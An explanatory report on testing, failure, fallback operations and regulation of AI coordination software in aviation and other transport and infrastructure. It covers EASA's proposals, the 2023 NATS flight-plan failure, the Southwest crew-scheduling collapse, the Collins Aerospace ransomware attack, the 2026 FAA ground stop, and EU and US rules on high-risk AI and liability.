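Boston's figures may also be too high because the city uses the system to find congested places, and a junction picked during an unusually bad month will probably improve anyway. The city could check by choosing 100 suitable junctions and retiming a random half first. It could also switch between the old and new timings on alternate weeks. Engineers should measure the surrounding streets as well, because drivers may reroute through a junction once it gets faster.

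### What EASA proposes

On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a draft set of specifications that proposes more systematic ways to test aviation software that learns from data. EASA drafted it partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the draft covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). Under EASA's definitions, a Level 2 system can take automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. A tool that only recommends reroutes would probably be at Level 1, and one that makes them unless somebody objects would be at Level 2.

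The draft is general, and EASA planned a second draft in 2026 to apply it to particular parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the agency also wants to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. Such experiments could suit coordination systems, as long as the operator does not treat a crowded sector as low-risk just because controllers will keep the aircraft apart.

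In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, and covers Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation closed on 12 August. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a September summary of the agency's work for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists the first draft and the new guidance but no second draft.

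According to the summary, an applicant has to define the system's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work, and provide evidence that it performs safely and reliably within them. The evidence should cover abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal operations. Because a learned model depends on its training data, the applicant must also explain how it selected and labelled the data and whether the data represents real operations. For a rerouting tool, the applicant might have to show that the training data included enough winter storms, or else state that staff should not use the tool during them.

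EASA would adjust the qualification effort to the risk. A tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A reviewer who approves a reroute using the same storm map as the software, for instance, provides little independent verification.

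These requirements are sensible, but the summary sets no pass mark, such as a maximum error or a minimum number of storms. That is understandable in guidance that covers everything from cockpits to maintenance, but an operator and its regulator would have to agree on the figures for each system. EASA's questions would apply equally well to SMART, although EASA has no authority over it.

### Updates and drift after approval

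Approval applies to a particular version of the software, but suppliers keep releasing new ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes this point about autonomous vehicles, which companies typically update during road tests, so the results come from several versions. If SMART's supplier released a new version every month, and reroutes continued at the rate of the Washington trial, each version would have only about 108 cases. Even with no failures, the upper bound on each version's failure rate would be 2.8%.

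Combining results across versions is reasonable if the changes are small and unlikely to affect the recommendations. But a small change in code can have a large effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. Retraining also counts as an update, even if the code stays the same, because the system may then give different advice for the same storm.

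EASA's framework includes configuration control, which means tracking which version is in use and what has changed. An operator could go further and repeat the early stages of testing for each update. Engineers would replay a fixed set of difficult days and examine every recommendation that differs from the old version's. They should keep some of those days secret from the supplier, which might otherwise tune the software to pass. The new version could then run beside the old one for a few weeks without affecting traffic.

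The operator should also be able to return to the old version quickly. This can be difficult because a partner may have changed its data format in the meantime, and the old version may be unable to read the new format.

A system can also become less reliable even when nobody updates it. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after approval. For a rerouting tool, the operator could set limits in advance, such as a 20% rise in the forecast error over a month. If the error crossed the limit, the operator would go back to running the system without letting its output take effect until engineers found the cause. The engineers would need to separate cases where staff acted on a warning from cases where they did not, since only the second group directly shows whether the forecasts have got worse.

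## How failures spread, and how operations continue without the system

Testing and monitoring make failures rarer, but sooner or later an operator has to work without its coordination system, because the software has stopped or because nobody trusts it. Four failures between 2022 and 2026 show how failures spread and what recovery involves. There is no evidence that machine learning caused any of them, but they are relevant because coordination systems rely on the same kinds of software, networks and suppliers.

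### Britain, August 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the British air traffic company NATS received a flight plan for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris. Its software had to work out where the aircraft would leave British airspace. EUROCONTROL had added waypoints to the plan, as usual, and the software accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it. It rejected two candidates that didn't match, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it.

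The software treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains that the two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

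NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate codes and included it in the specification, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed it when writing the code. The software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the failure rate was below about one in five million plans. Because the software had been in use for about five years, failures could still occur as often as roughly every 20 months.

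Controllers could keep working at first because their own system held the next four hours of flight data. Staff entered plans by hand but could manage only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS began limiting traffic at 11:00 and cut it to 30 flights an hour at 13:00.

The repair was slow partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so the software stopped again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The company estimates that it then took no more than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan out of the queue.

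About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 were more than three hours late. The review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest's collapse began with a winter storm that affected airlines across the United States. The others recovered relatively quickly, as WPR reported, but Southwest kept cancelling flights because it had lost track of its crews. When an airline cancels a flight, the crew may be in the wrong city for their next one, and the airline has to find replacements who are nearby, rested and within their legal hours. Southwest's scheduling software could not keep up with so many changes, so crews had to phone in their locations and staff matched them to aircraft by hand. A new plan could be out of date before staff finished it, because further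 cancellations had displaced more crews.

Southwest had enough aircraft and crews for many more flights, but could not bring them together. It eventually cut its schedule to about a third of its normal size for several days to move them back into position. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights. *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for 2022 holiday service meltdown* (Muntean and Isidore, 2023) puts this at nearly half of the airline's schedule for the period.

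### Collins Aerospace, September 2025

Late on 19 September 2025, criminals attacked software that the American company Collins Aerospace supplies to airports so that airlines can share check-in desks and gates. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed three days later that the attackers had used ransomware, which locks an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment. The attack disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports at the same time, though their runways and air traffic control worked normally.

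Staff checked passengers in by hand, which was too slow for a full schedule. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's departures because Collins could not yet deliver a secure version of the software. The disruption lasted several days. The number of travellers it affected is uncertain.

Shared suppliers are attractive targets because one successful attack can reach many operators. An attacker can also time the attack for a busy weekend and look for the backup systems. Recovery takes longer than after an accident because engineers must make sure the attacker is gone before they reconnect anything.

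An attack that altered data could be harder to detect than one that locked it. If an attacker took ten minutes off every expected turnaround time, a coordination system would keep producing plans that looked normal, and staff might blame the ground handlers when aircraft were late.

Public operators have their own weaknesses. The US Transportation Department's inspector general examined the FAA's 45 high-impact computer systems and found that the agency had not put all the required security controls in place. The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and operational complexity, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. It promised to carry out the auditors' recommendations by the end of 2026. The audit ended in January 2026, before SMART went into use.

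### The United States, November 2026

The American ground stop of 13 November 2026 began with maintenance at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, which runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing a copper line with fibre-optic cable. A technician had tried to install a new router on 21 October and failed, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress. When he returned, the technician did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, and he forced the installation through. This flooded the backup copper line with messages, which then spread across the network, according to Bedford's account in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

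The network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable. Controllers noticed inconsistent radar and communications data at 15:36 Eastern time. The FAA stopped departures at 15:54 and allowed them again at 20:15, according to IBTimes UK's *What Caused the US FAA Ground Stop*. The instability affected 17 of the 22 en-route centres, but some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

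To stabilise the network, L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution (MeriTalk, *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Bedford said there was no evidence of an AI-related problem (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

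The companies and officials still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the company configured the new router wrongly. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made the older routers, found in a post-mortem that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature at the edge of the network that was better suited to the centre. Cisco also found that slow detection had prolonged the trouble. The maker of the new router says the device worked as configured. These explanations partly overlap, because compatible routers can still fail to work together if one is configured wrongly.

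Duffy said the work took place on a Friday afternoon because the department expected a problem at such a remote site to have little or no effect on the national airspace (KSL, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). Two months earlier, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) had warned that the FAA's modernisation programme had 11,389 separate project schedules and no integrated one. The FAA was planning several installations at the same sites, generally without arranging them to limit the effect on controllers. A better schedule might have moved the work to a quiet night, though it would not have repaired the fibre line.

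In all four cases, the recovery depended on somebody reducing traffic or isolating the fault.

| Failure | Length of the main failure | Length of the wider disruption | People affected | How staff recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British flight plans | Six hours | About a week | Over 700,000 | Removed the faulty plan from the queue |
| Southwest's crews | Several days | 21 to 31 December | Over 2 million | Cut the schedule to about a third |
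| Collins Aerospace's check-in software | Several days | Several days | Uncertain | Worked by hand while the supplier restored the software |
| American network | Under five hours | About three days | About 1.5 million | Blocked traffic from two sites |

The British and American disruptions lasted far longer than the faults. After the British failure, other flights filled quickly, so some passengers did not get home until the following weekend. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days in the United States, though some of these flights might have been cancelled anyway.

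### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is one cause that disables a system and its backup together. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both will fail on about one day in a million. Now suppose that 10% of failures have a cause that affects both. The chance of losing both is then approximately

0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

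If the two systems share one in ten causes of failure, they are therefore about 100 times as likely to fail together as they would be if they shared none. In the British case, the main system and its backup shared every software fault. The backup protected NATS mainly against broken hardware and lost connections, as it was meant to.

Two systems can also share a network, a supplier or a source of information. At El Dorado, the backup line carried the flood of messages to the rest of the network. An operator that keeps two coordination systems gains little if both use the same late radar feed. Even planners working on paper will be working from late data if they take the storm's position from that feed. A second forecasting model trained on the same ten storms as the first may well make the same mistakes.

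One remedy is to write a second, different program. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the review that the cost of developing, integrating and checking the software was a major obstacle. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of another air traffic organisation that had a second program for flight plans. A second team working from the same specification might have remembered the rule about duplicate codes, but it could also have made other mistakes.

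A simpler option was for the backup to refuse the plan that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the same data from reaching both systems.

An operator has to find shared causes of failure before it can remove them. NATS said in its own investigation that frequent changes made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of its systems. It classed this as a minor finding, but the Civil Aviation Authority's review panel considered it a major one. A complete map may be unrealistic, but an operator could at least list the power, network, data, software and suppliers that its most important system shares with the fallback.

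### Stopping, or carrying on with bad advice

When a coordination system stops, it causes immediate trouble, but everyone knows about it. A system that keeps giving bad advice that seems plausible can do more harm, because nobody looks for another way to work. Suppose a hub airport handles 800 flights a day, and a fault in its gate plan delays each one by two minutes. Few people would notice, but the delays would add up to about 27 hours a day and more than 9,700 hours a year.

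There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a coordination system that learns from data caused a major transport disruption. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because many are new or only make recommendations. Investigators also usually begin with an outage, so they can miss a bad forecast whose effects look like a weather delay.

The NATS software stopped when its result made no sense, which kept bad data from controllers but also blocked hundreds of good plans an hour because of a single bad one. The review panel thought the software should have quarantined the suspicious plan. NATS replied that the software had no way to distinguish an error affecting one plan from an error affecting many. Frequentis Comsoft pointed out that messages had to stay in order because later ones update earlier ones. Both arguments have some merit. A compromise would be to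 quarantine the first bad plan along with any later messages about the same flight, and to stop everything if three different flights cause the same error within ten minutes.

In the American failure, equipment kept running but gave inconsistent data, so people had to decide when to stop. "No facilities went dark. Nothing was fully lost," Bedford said, according to Hindustan Times' *How one router flooding the FAA's network forced a nationwide US ground*. The FAA halted departures 18 minutes after controllers first noticed the problem. A bad forecast would probably take longer to recognise, because it is seldom as obviously inconsistent as a flickering radar picture.

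### Why a full schedule recovers slowly

Good coordination can also make an outage more harmful. Suppose a hub has a demand of 50 movements an hour and a normal capacity of 60. Its coordination system fails for four hours, during which staff can handle only 24 movements an hour by hand. Let d be the demand, c the normal capacity, m the manual capacity and T the length of the outage. Then

backlog = (d − m) × T = (50 − 24) × 4 = 104 movements

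time to clear it = backlog / (c − d) = 104 / (60 − 50) = 10.4 hours

If the system plans so well that the hub can schedule 57 movements an hour, the same outage leaves a backlog of 132 movements, only 27% larger. But the hub then has room for just three extra movements an hour, so it needs 44 hours to clear the backlog at constant demand.

The total delay grows even faster than the backlog. The number of waiting flights rises steadily during the outage and then falls steadily, so the total delay is half the largest backlog multiplied by the time from the start of the outage until the queue clears.

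| Case | Backlog | Hours to clear | Total delay in flight-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scheduled an hour | 104 | 10.4 | 749 |
| 55 scheduled an hour | 124 | 24.8 | 1,786 |
| 57 scheduled an hour | 132 | 44 | 3,168 |
| 57 scheduled, manual capacity of 36 | 84 | 28 | 1,344 |
| 57 scheduled, outage of two hours | 66 | 22 | 792 |

In practice, demand varies. A hub that could work through the night might clear all 132 movements in little more than two hours once the scheduled flights ended. But many airports restrict night flights, and crews may have reached their legal limits by then. The hub could also cancel flights. To recover within 10.4 hours, the fuller hub would have to cancel about 101 of the 132, while the hub with 50 movements an hour would not have to cancel any.

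The calculation also assumes that the hub regains full capacity as soon as the software works. Southwest's experience suggests that recovery takes longer, because aircraft can be ready to fly while their crews are in another city.

### A fallback that people can use

The fallback is the reduced way of working that staff use when the coordination system is unavailable or they don't trust it. They need to know when to switch to it. An operator might switch when radar data is more than ten minutes old, or when the forecast has been off by more than 30% for an hour. One person should have the authority to make that decision. NATS managed its incident through joint decisions, and the review found that nobody was accountable for the overall response.

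Partners need to hear about the switch quickly. NATS did not tell EUROCONTROL that it needed restrictions until more than two hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. Airlines and airports told the review they would have preferred an early warning, even of a problem that NATS soon fixed. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. An agreed message asking partners to prepare but not yet cancel anything might satisfy both sides.

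Staff then need a plan to start from, but the latest one may be the wrong choice because bad data could have affected it before anyone noticed. If a data feed went wrong at 14:00 and staff discovered this at 14:40, they should return to a plan from before 14:00 and correct it for what has happened since. The operator has to save plans regularly, perhaps every 15 minutes, somewhere staff can reach without the system.

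Saved plans also go out of date. NATS considered storing more than four hours of flight data but concluded that this would hardly help, because after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could enter by hand.

Manual work has to be simple enough for staff to do in a busy control room. They cannot compare thousands of possible plans, but they can keep flights in timetable order, stop most gate changes and accept a fixed number of arrivals an hour. The operator should measure how many movements staff can handle this way, since an estimate made years ago may be too high if they have lost practice. NATS had only seven terminals for manual entry at its main centre, and staff at its other centre were not trained to enter full plans. The review recommended regular rehearsals for the whole industry. A report on a NATS failure in December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint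 planning.

Spare capacity, such as reserve crews, empty gates or gaps in the timetable, helps staff clear the backlog. At the hub with 57 movements an hour, one hour with no scheduled flights would clear 60 delayed ones, which would take 20 hours under the normal timetable. A gap in the late afternoon would be expensive because travellers want to fly then, but it would also absorb small delays on ordinary days.

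Restarting the system is risky because the original fault may still be there, as NATS engineers discovered each time they reconnected the software. Engineers should hold back new data until they have found the cause, then test the software before it affects traffic. They also have to enter the changes staff made by hand. If a planner moved an aircraft to gate 22 by telephone, the software may still show that gate as empty and send another aircraft there. The operator could run the system for half an hour without acting on its recommendations, compare its plan with where aircraft actually are, and then raise traffic in steps. NATS successfully processed test plans at 13:26, resumed automatic processing at 14:27 and started lifting restrictions almost an hour later.

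### Whether the fallback is worth its cost

A fallback that matches the normal system is usually too expensive. NATS estimated that providing 80% of its software's processing capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. To break even, they would have to prevent the entire cost of a failure like the one in August 2023 every seven to nine years, which is close to the interval between that failure and the one in December 2014. They would have prevented only part of that cost, and NATS expected so much manual entry to cause unacceptable errors. The review panel was probably right to accept that the extra staff would not be worthwhile.

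Shortening an outage can be a better investment than raising manual capacity. In the hub example, total delay rises with the square of the outage's length, so halving the outage cuts the delay by three-quarters. Raising manual capacity by half, from 24 to 36 movements an hour, cuts the delay by 58%. NATS estimated that having a specialist engineer on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested having one on site only in busy periods. Calling the supplier after one hour instead of four would cost much less, and might have shortened the 2023 failure by several hours.

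The operator should also compare the harm from outages with the gain from a fuller schedule. Scheduling 57 movements an hour instead of 50 for 16 hours a day would add about 41,000 movements a year. One four-hour outage would then cause about 2,400 more flight-hours of delay than under the lighter schedule. That is about three and a half minutes of delay for each extra movement, so the fuller schedule could easily be worthwhile if outages are rare. The estimate leaves out missed connections, hotel rooms and crews who reach their limit on working hours. The harm also falls on people who happen to travel during the outage, while the benefit is spread over the whole year.

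The hub could also choose a schedule between the two extremes. At 55 movements an hour, it would keep five of the seven extra movements and reduce the total delay from an outage by 44%. An operator may have little reason to do this if it earns money from every movement and airlines bear most of the cost of disruption. Regulators have not always pressed for it either. When the Civil Aviation Authority chose which of NATS's systems to audit, it did not normally consider how much traffic the fallback could handle, as long as the fallback was safe. The review panel recommended giving this capacity more weight.

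## Rules and responsibility

In October 2026 lawmakers asked the FAA who would be responsible if one of SMART's recommendations contributed to a safety incident. Representative April McClain Delaney wanted the agency to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong", AVweb reported. The FAA usually answers that its staff decide whether to act on each recommendation. Those staff are the last people to handle a bad recommendation, but they may not be the ones best able to prevent it.

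### One bad recommendation and five parties

In the earlier example, old radar data sends a flight into the storm it was meant to avoid. Suppose the images are late because the data provider's connection slows down in bad weather. The provider labels each image with the time it was sent, not the time it was recorded, so the coordination system treats the images as current. The reviewer has only the same images and accepts the route. The pilots see the storm too late to avoid it, and a passenger breaks her leg in the turbulence.

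| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | The connection and the time label | That its images arrived late in storms |
| Supplier | How the software checks the age of its data | What the time label meant, if it had tested the feed |
| Operator | The choice of data, the settings and the reviewer's workload | That reroutes had gone badly in earlier storms |
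| Reviewer | Whether to accept the route | Very little, unless she had a separate radar display |
| Regulator | The conditions for using the system | That nobody had tested it with late data, if it had asked |

The reviewer had the last chance to stop the mistake but knew the least about it. The data provider could have fixed the label easily, but may not have known that anyone used its images to choose routes. The operator was probably in the best position to prevent the accident, because it chose the system, decided how much time the reviewer had and could see the results of earlier storms.

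Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating operational decisions to autonomous systems makes it less clear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and owners. One practical remedy is for the operator to compensate the passenger and then recover some of the money from the supplier or data provider under its contracts. The passenger would have a single organisation to pursue, and the operator would have a reason to set a maximum age for radar data in those contracts. If the reviewer had ignored a clear warning that the images were old, she would deserve more of the blame, but her employer would normally still have to compensate the passenger.

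In the United States, the FAA both operates and regulates air traffic control. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the FAA's existing powers generally allow it to govern AI in aviation. But an agency may find it easier to use such powers against an aircraft manufacturer than against its own traffic managers. Britain separates the two roles, so the Civil Aviation Authority could commission a critical review of NATS after the failure of August 2023.

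### The safety component test

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and, among those it allows, applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. In the Act, the supplier of a system is the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer". A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 2 does not mention aviation or railways.

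The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The regulation excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of purposes such as efficiency, performance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

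A supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an efficiency tool. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an example from the guidance on regulated products. Software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient counts as a safety component, because its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous behaviour or triggering a safe stop. Its user must also be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this test "a narrow gateway". Because the test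 depends partly on the user, the same software could be high-risk for one customer but not for another, and a customer does not have to tell its supplier that it has critical status.

The European Commission published these draft guidelines in May, before the EU adopted the July amendments. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

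Under the draft, human review does not change a system's classification because it does not change the system's purpose. A supplier can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not simply because a person must approve the output.

The AI Act treats aviation and rail separately, in Section B of Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under the laws in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for each sector. The section's entry for general aviation safety law covers only drones and their equipment, but the Act also amended the aviation law so that future rules on air traffic management must reflect the same requirements. The July regulation extended this to other areas, including aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

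The Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU that sell their systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But if SMART's American supplier sold the tool to a European air traffic authority, its obligations would depend mainly on aviation rules still being drafted, including those EASA has proposed.

### Road signals, gates and power grids

The Commission's draft lists software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes that may affect safety. Google's Green Light, which recommends timings to city engineers, seems closer to the excluded platform. But if engineers accepted every recommendation without checking it, Green Light would have much the same effect on the street as software that changes the lights itself.

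The draft also says regulators should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Many traffic signals have a separate device that stops conflicting directions from getting a green light together, which weakens the case for calling the timing software a safety component. But the Commission counts a system that gives some road users priority as a safety component, partly because its failure could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances, and a bad timing plan could do the same.

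Gate allocation software would probably not be high-risk. Point 2 does not list airports, and the software's purpose is efficiency. It could contribute to an injury by sending a large aircraft to a stand that is too small, but that alone would not make it high-risk, because it is not normally part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment. The airport would still have to support AI literacy among its staff. This duty applies to all AI systems but does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

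Point 2 covers electricity, so the classification of grid software depends on what the software does. The draft excludes a system that forecasts imbalances over 15-minute intervals because the Commission sees no direct link to potential harm, though it accepts that a malfunction "can affect grid stability". But the July text includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a blackout can endanger people who rely on medical equipment at home. The final guidelines will need to explain how direct the link must be.

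The draft's examples of anomaly detection are also hard to reconcile. The draft classifies software as high-risk if it finds anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, but not if it finds them for a human operator to check. This seems to give human review an importance that it doesn't have elsewhere in the draft. These would be good examples for the European Commission to revise, since it describes its examples as open to revision.

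The case for classifying software as high-risk would be strongest when it balances the grid by switching loads or batteries without approval. A supplier could not avoid that classification by selling the forecasting and switching parts separately, because the draft treats linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together.

| System | Sector in point 2? | Likely classification |
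|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights by itself | Yes | High-risk if the user is a critical entity |
| Recommends signal timings | Yes | Probably not high-risk, though arguable |
| Allocates airport gates | No | Probably not high-risk |
| Forecasts grid imbalances | Yes | Not high-risk under the draft, less certain under the July text |
| Balances the grid by itself | Yes | Probably high-risk if the user is a critical entity |

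The duties for systems in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Suppliers will have to decide whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

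The EU postponed these duties partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

### What a high-risk system requires

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the supplier must manage the product's risks, document how it works, assess whether it complies and register it, while the operator must manage the risks of using it.

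Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design should also help reviewers stay aware of the risk of trusting the system too much. Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

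These articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they do not set a maximum number of recommendations per hour or a minimum share of errors that she should catch. An operator could give her a stop button and training, then send her a recommendation every 90 seconds. A regulator might well find this oversight ineffective, but would have to argue this case by case.

The system must also record events automatically, and the supplier and operator must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is long enough for an audit a month after a decision but not for a lawsuit that an injured passenger brings after two years, so an operator would be wise to keep the logs for longer.

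Under the Act, the supplier must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A signalling failure that paralyses a city for a day and is then repaired might not qualify. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the supplier and the authorities immediately.

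An operator can also take on the supplier's duties. Suppose a city buys software that analyses traffic, and its engineers connect it directly to the lights. The city has given the software a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider. Under the July text, the original supplier must then give the city technical documentation and explain the software's known limitations and failure modes. This does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably add this condition to their contracts, so cities will need to check for it before they connect the software.

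### Duties that do not depend on AI

Two EU directives from 2022 apply to infrastructure whether or not it uses AI. NIS2 deals with cybersecurity, mainly at medium-sized and large organisations in sectors that include energy and transport. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) deals with other threats, such as floods, accidents and sabotage, at organisations that member states have identified as critical. Both cover air and rail transport, which point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act leaves out. The directives take effect through national laws, so details vary between countries.

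NIS2 requires organisations to prepare backups, recovery plans and crisis management. They must also consider the weaknesses of their direct suppliers, which matters for airports that rely on shared software like Collins Aerospace's. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. CER requires critical entities to assess their risks, including their dependence on other sectors, and take measures to keep services running or restore them. For an airport, this could include finding out how many flights its staff can handle without the gate software.

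Both directives have shorter reporting deadlines than the AI Act.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 for most others |
| NIS2 | Incidents that can cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
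| CER | Significant disruption of an essential service, or the potential for it | First notice in 24 hours, detailed report within a month where relevant |

These directives are better suited to outages than to bad advice from software that is still running. A four-hour failure of gate software at a busy airport is obvious, but software that keeps working and adds two minutes to every flight might never cause enough disruption on a single day to require a report. The cause also matters, because NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. That could include corrupted radar images but would not normally include a badly chosen weight in the software's objective.

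### High-impact AI in the United States

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The detailed definition includes critical infrastructure. Human oversight does not exempt a system from the category, as is also the case under the EU's draft guidelines.

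An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor its performance. It must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight, consult users and offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and should stop using high-impact systems that do not comply.

The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, including traffic control systems. Whether this covers a planning tool is debatable, but a tool that recommends routes across the country probably meets the definition, while one that only displays the weather might not. A recommendation is arguably a principal basis for a reroute if the manager who accepts it has no independent forecast, and a reroute can affect safety by adding traffic to a controller's airspace. The FAA could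 argue that SMART falls outside the definition because it aims to reduce delays and controllers still keep aircraft apart.

An agency can decide that a system in a presumed category is not high-impact, but must document its reasons. It can also grant waivers, or exempt a pilot that is limited in scale and duration. A pilot exemption might have been reasonable when SMART covered three Washington-area airports, but it would be much harder to justify after the expansion to all 22 en-route centres.

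Under the memorandum, agencies apply the requirements to themselves, and passengers have no obvious right to sue. The audit House Democrats have requested would partly make up for this, because it would cover much of what the memorandum requires.

### Suing the government over air traffic advice

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence when a private person would be liable. Courts have applied it to air traffic control for decades. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Union Trust* (1955), which followed a collision near Washington National Airport, a federal appeals court rejected the government's claim that it was immune from suits over its controllers' work. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), another appeals court held the government liable partly because controllers had not told a crew that visibility had worsened.

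The Act has a large exception for discretionary decisions. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), courts ask whether the employee had a real choice or broke a specific rule and, if there was a choice, whether it was the kind that involves public policy. The exception also protects much of the FAA's work as a regulator. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Court held that people could not sue over the agency's decision to check aircraft designs selectively.

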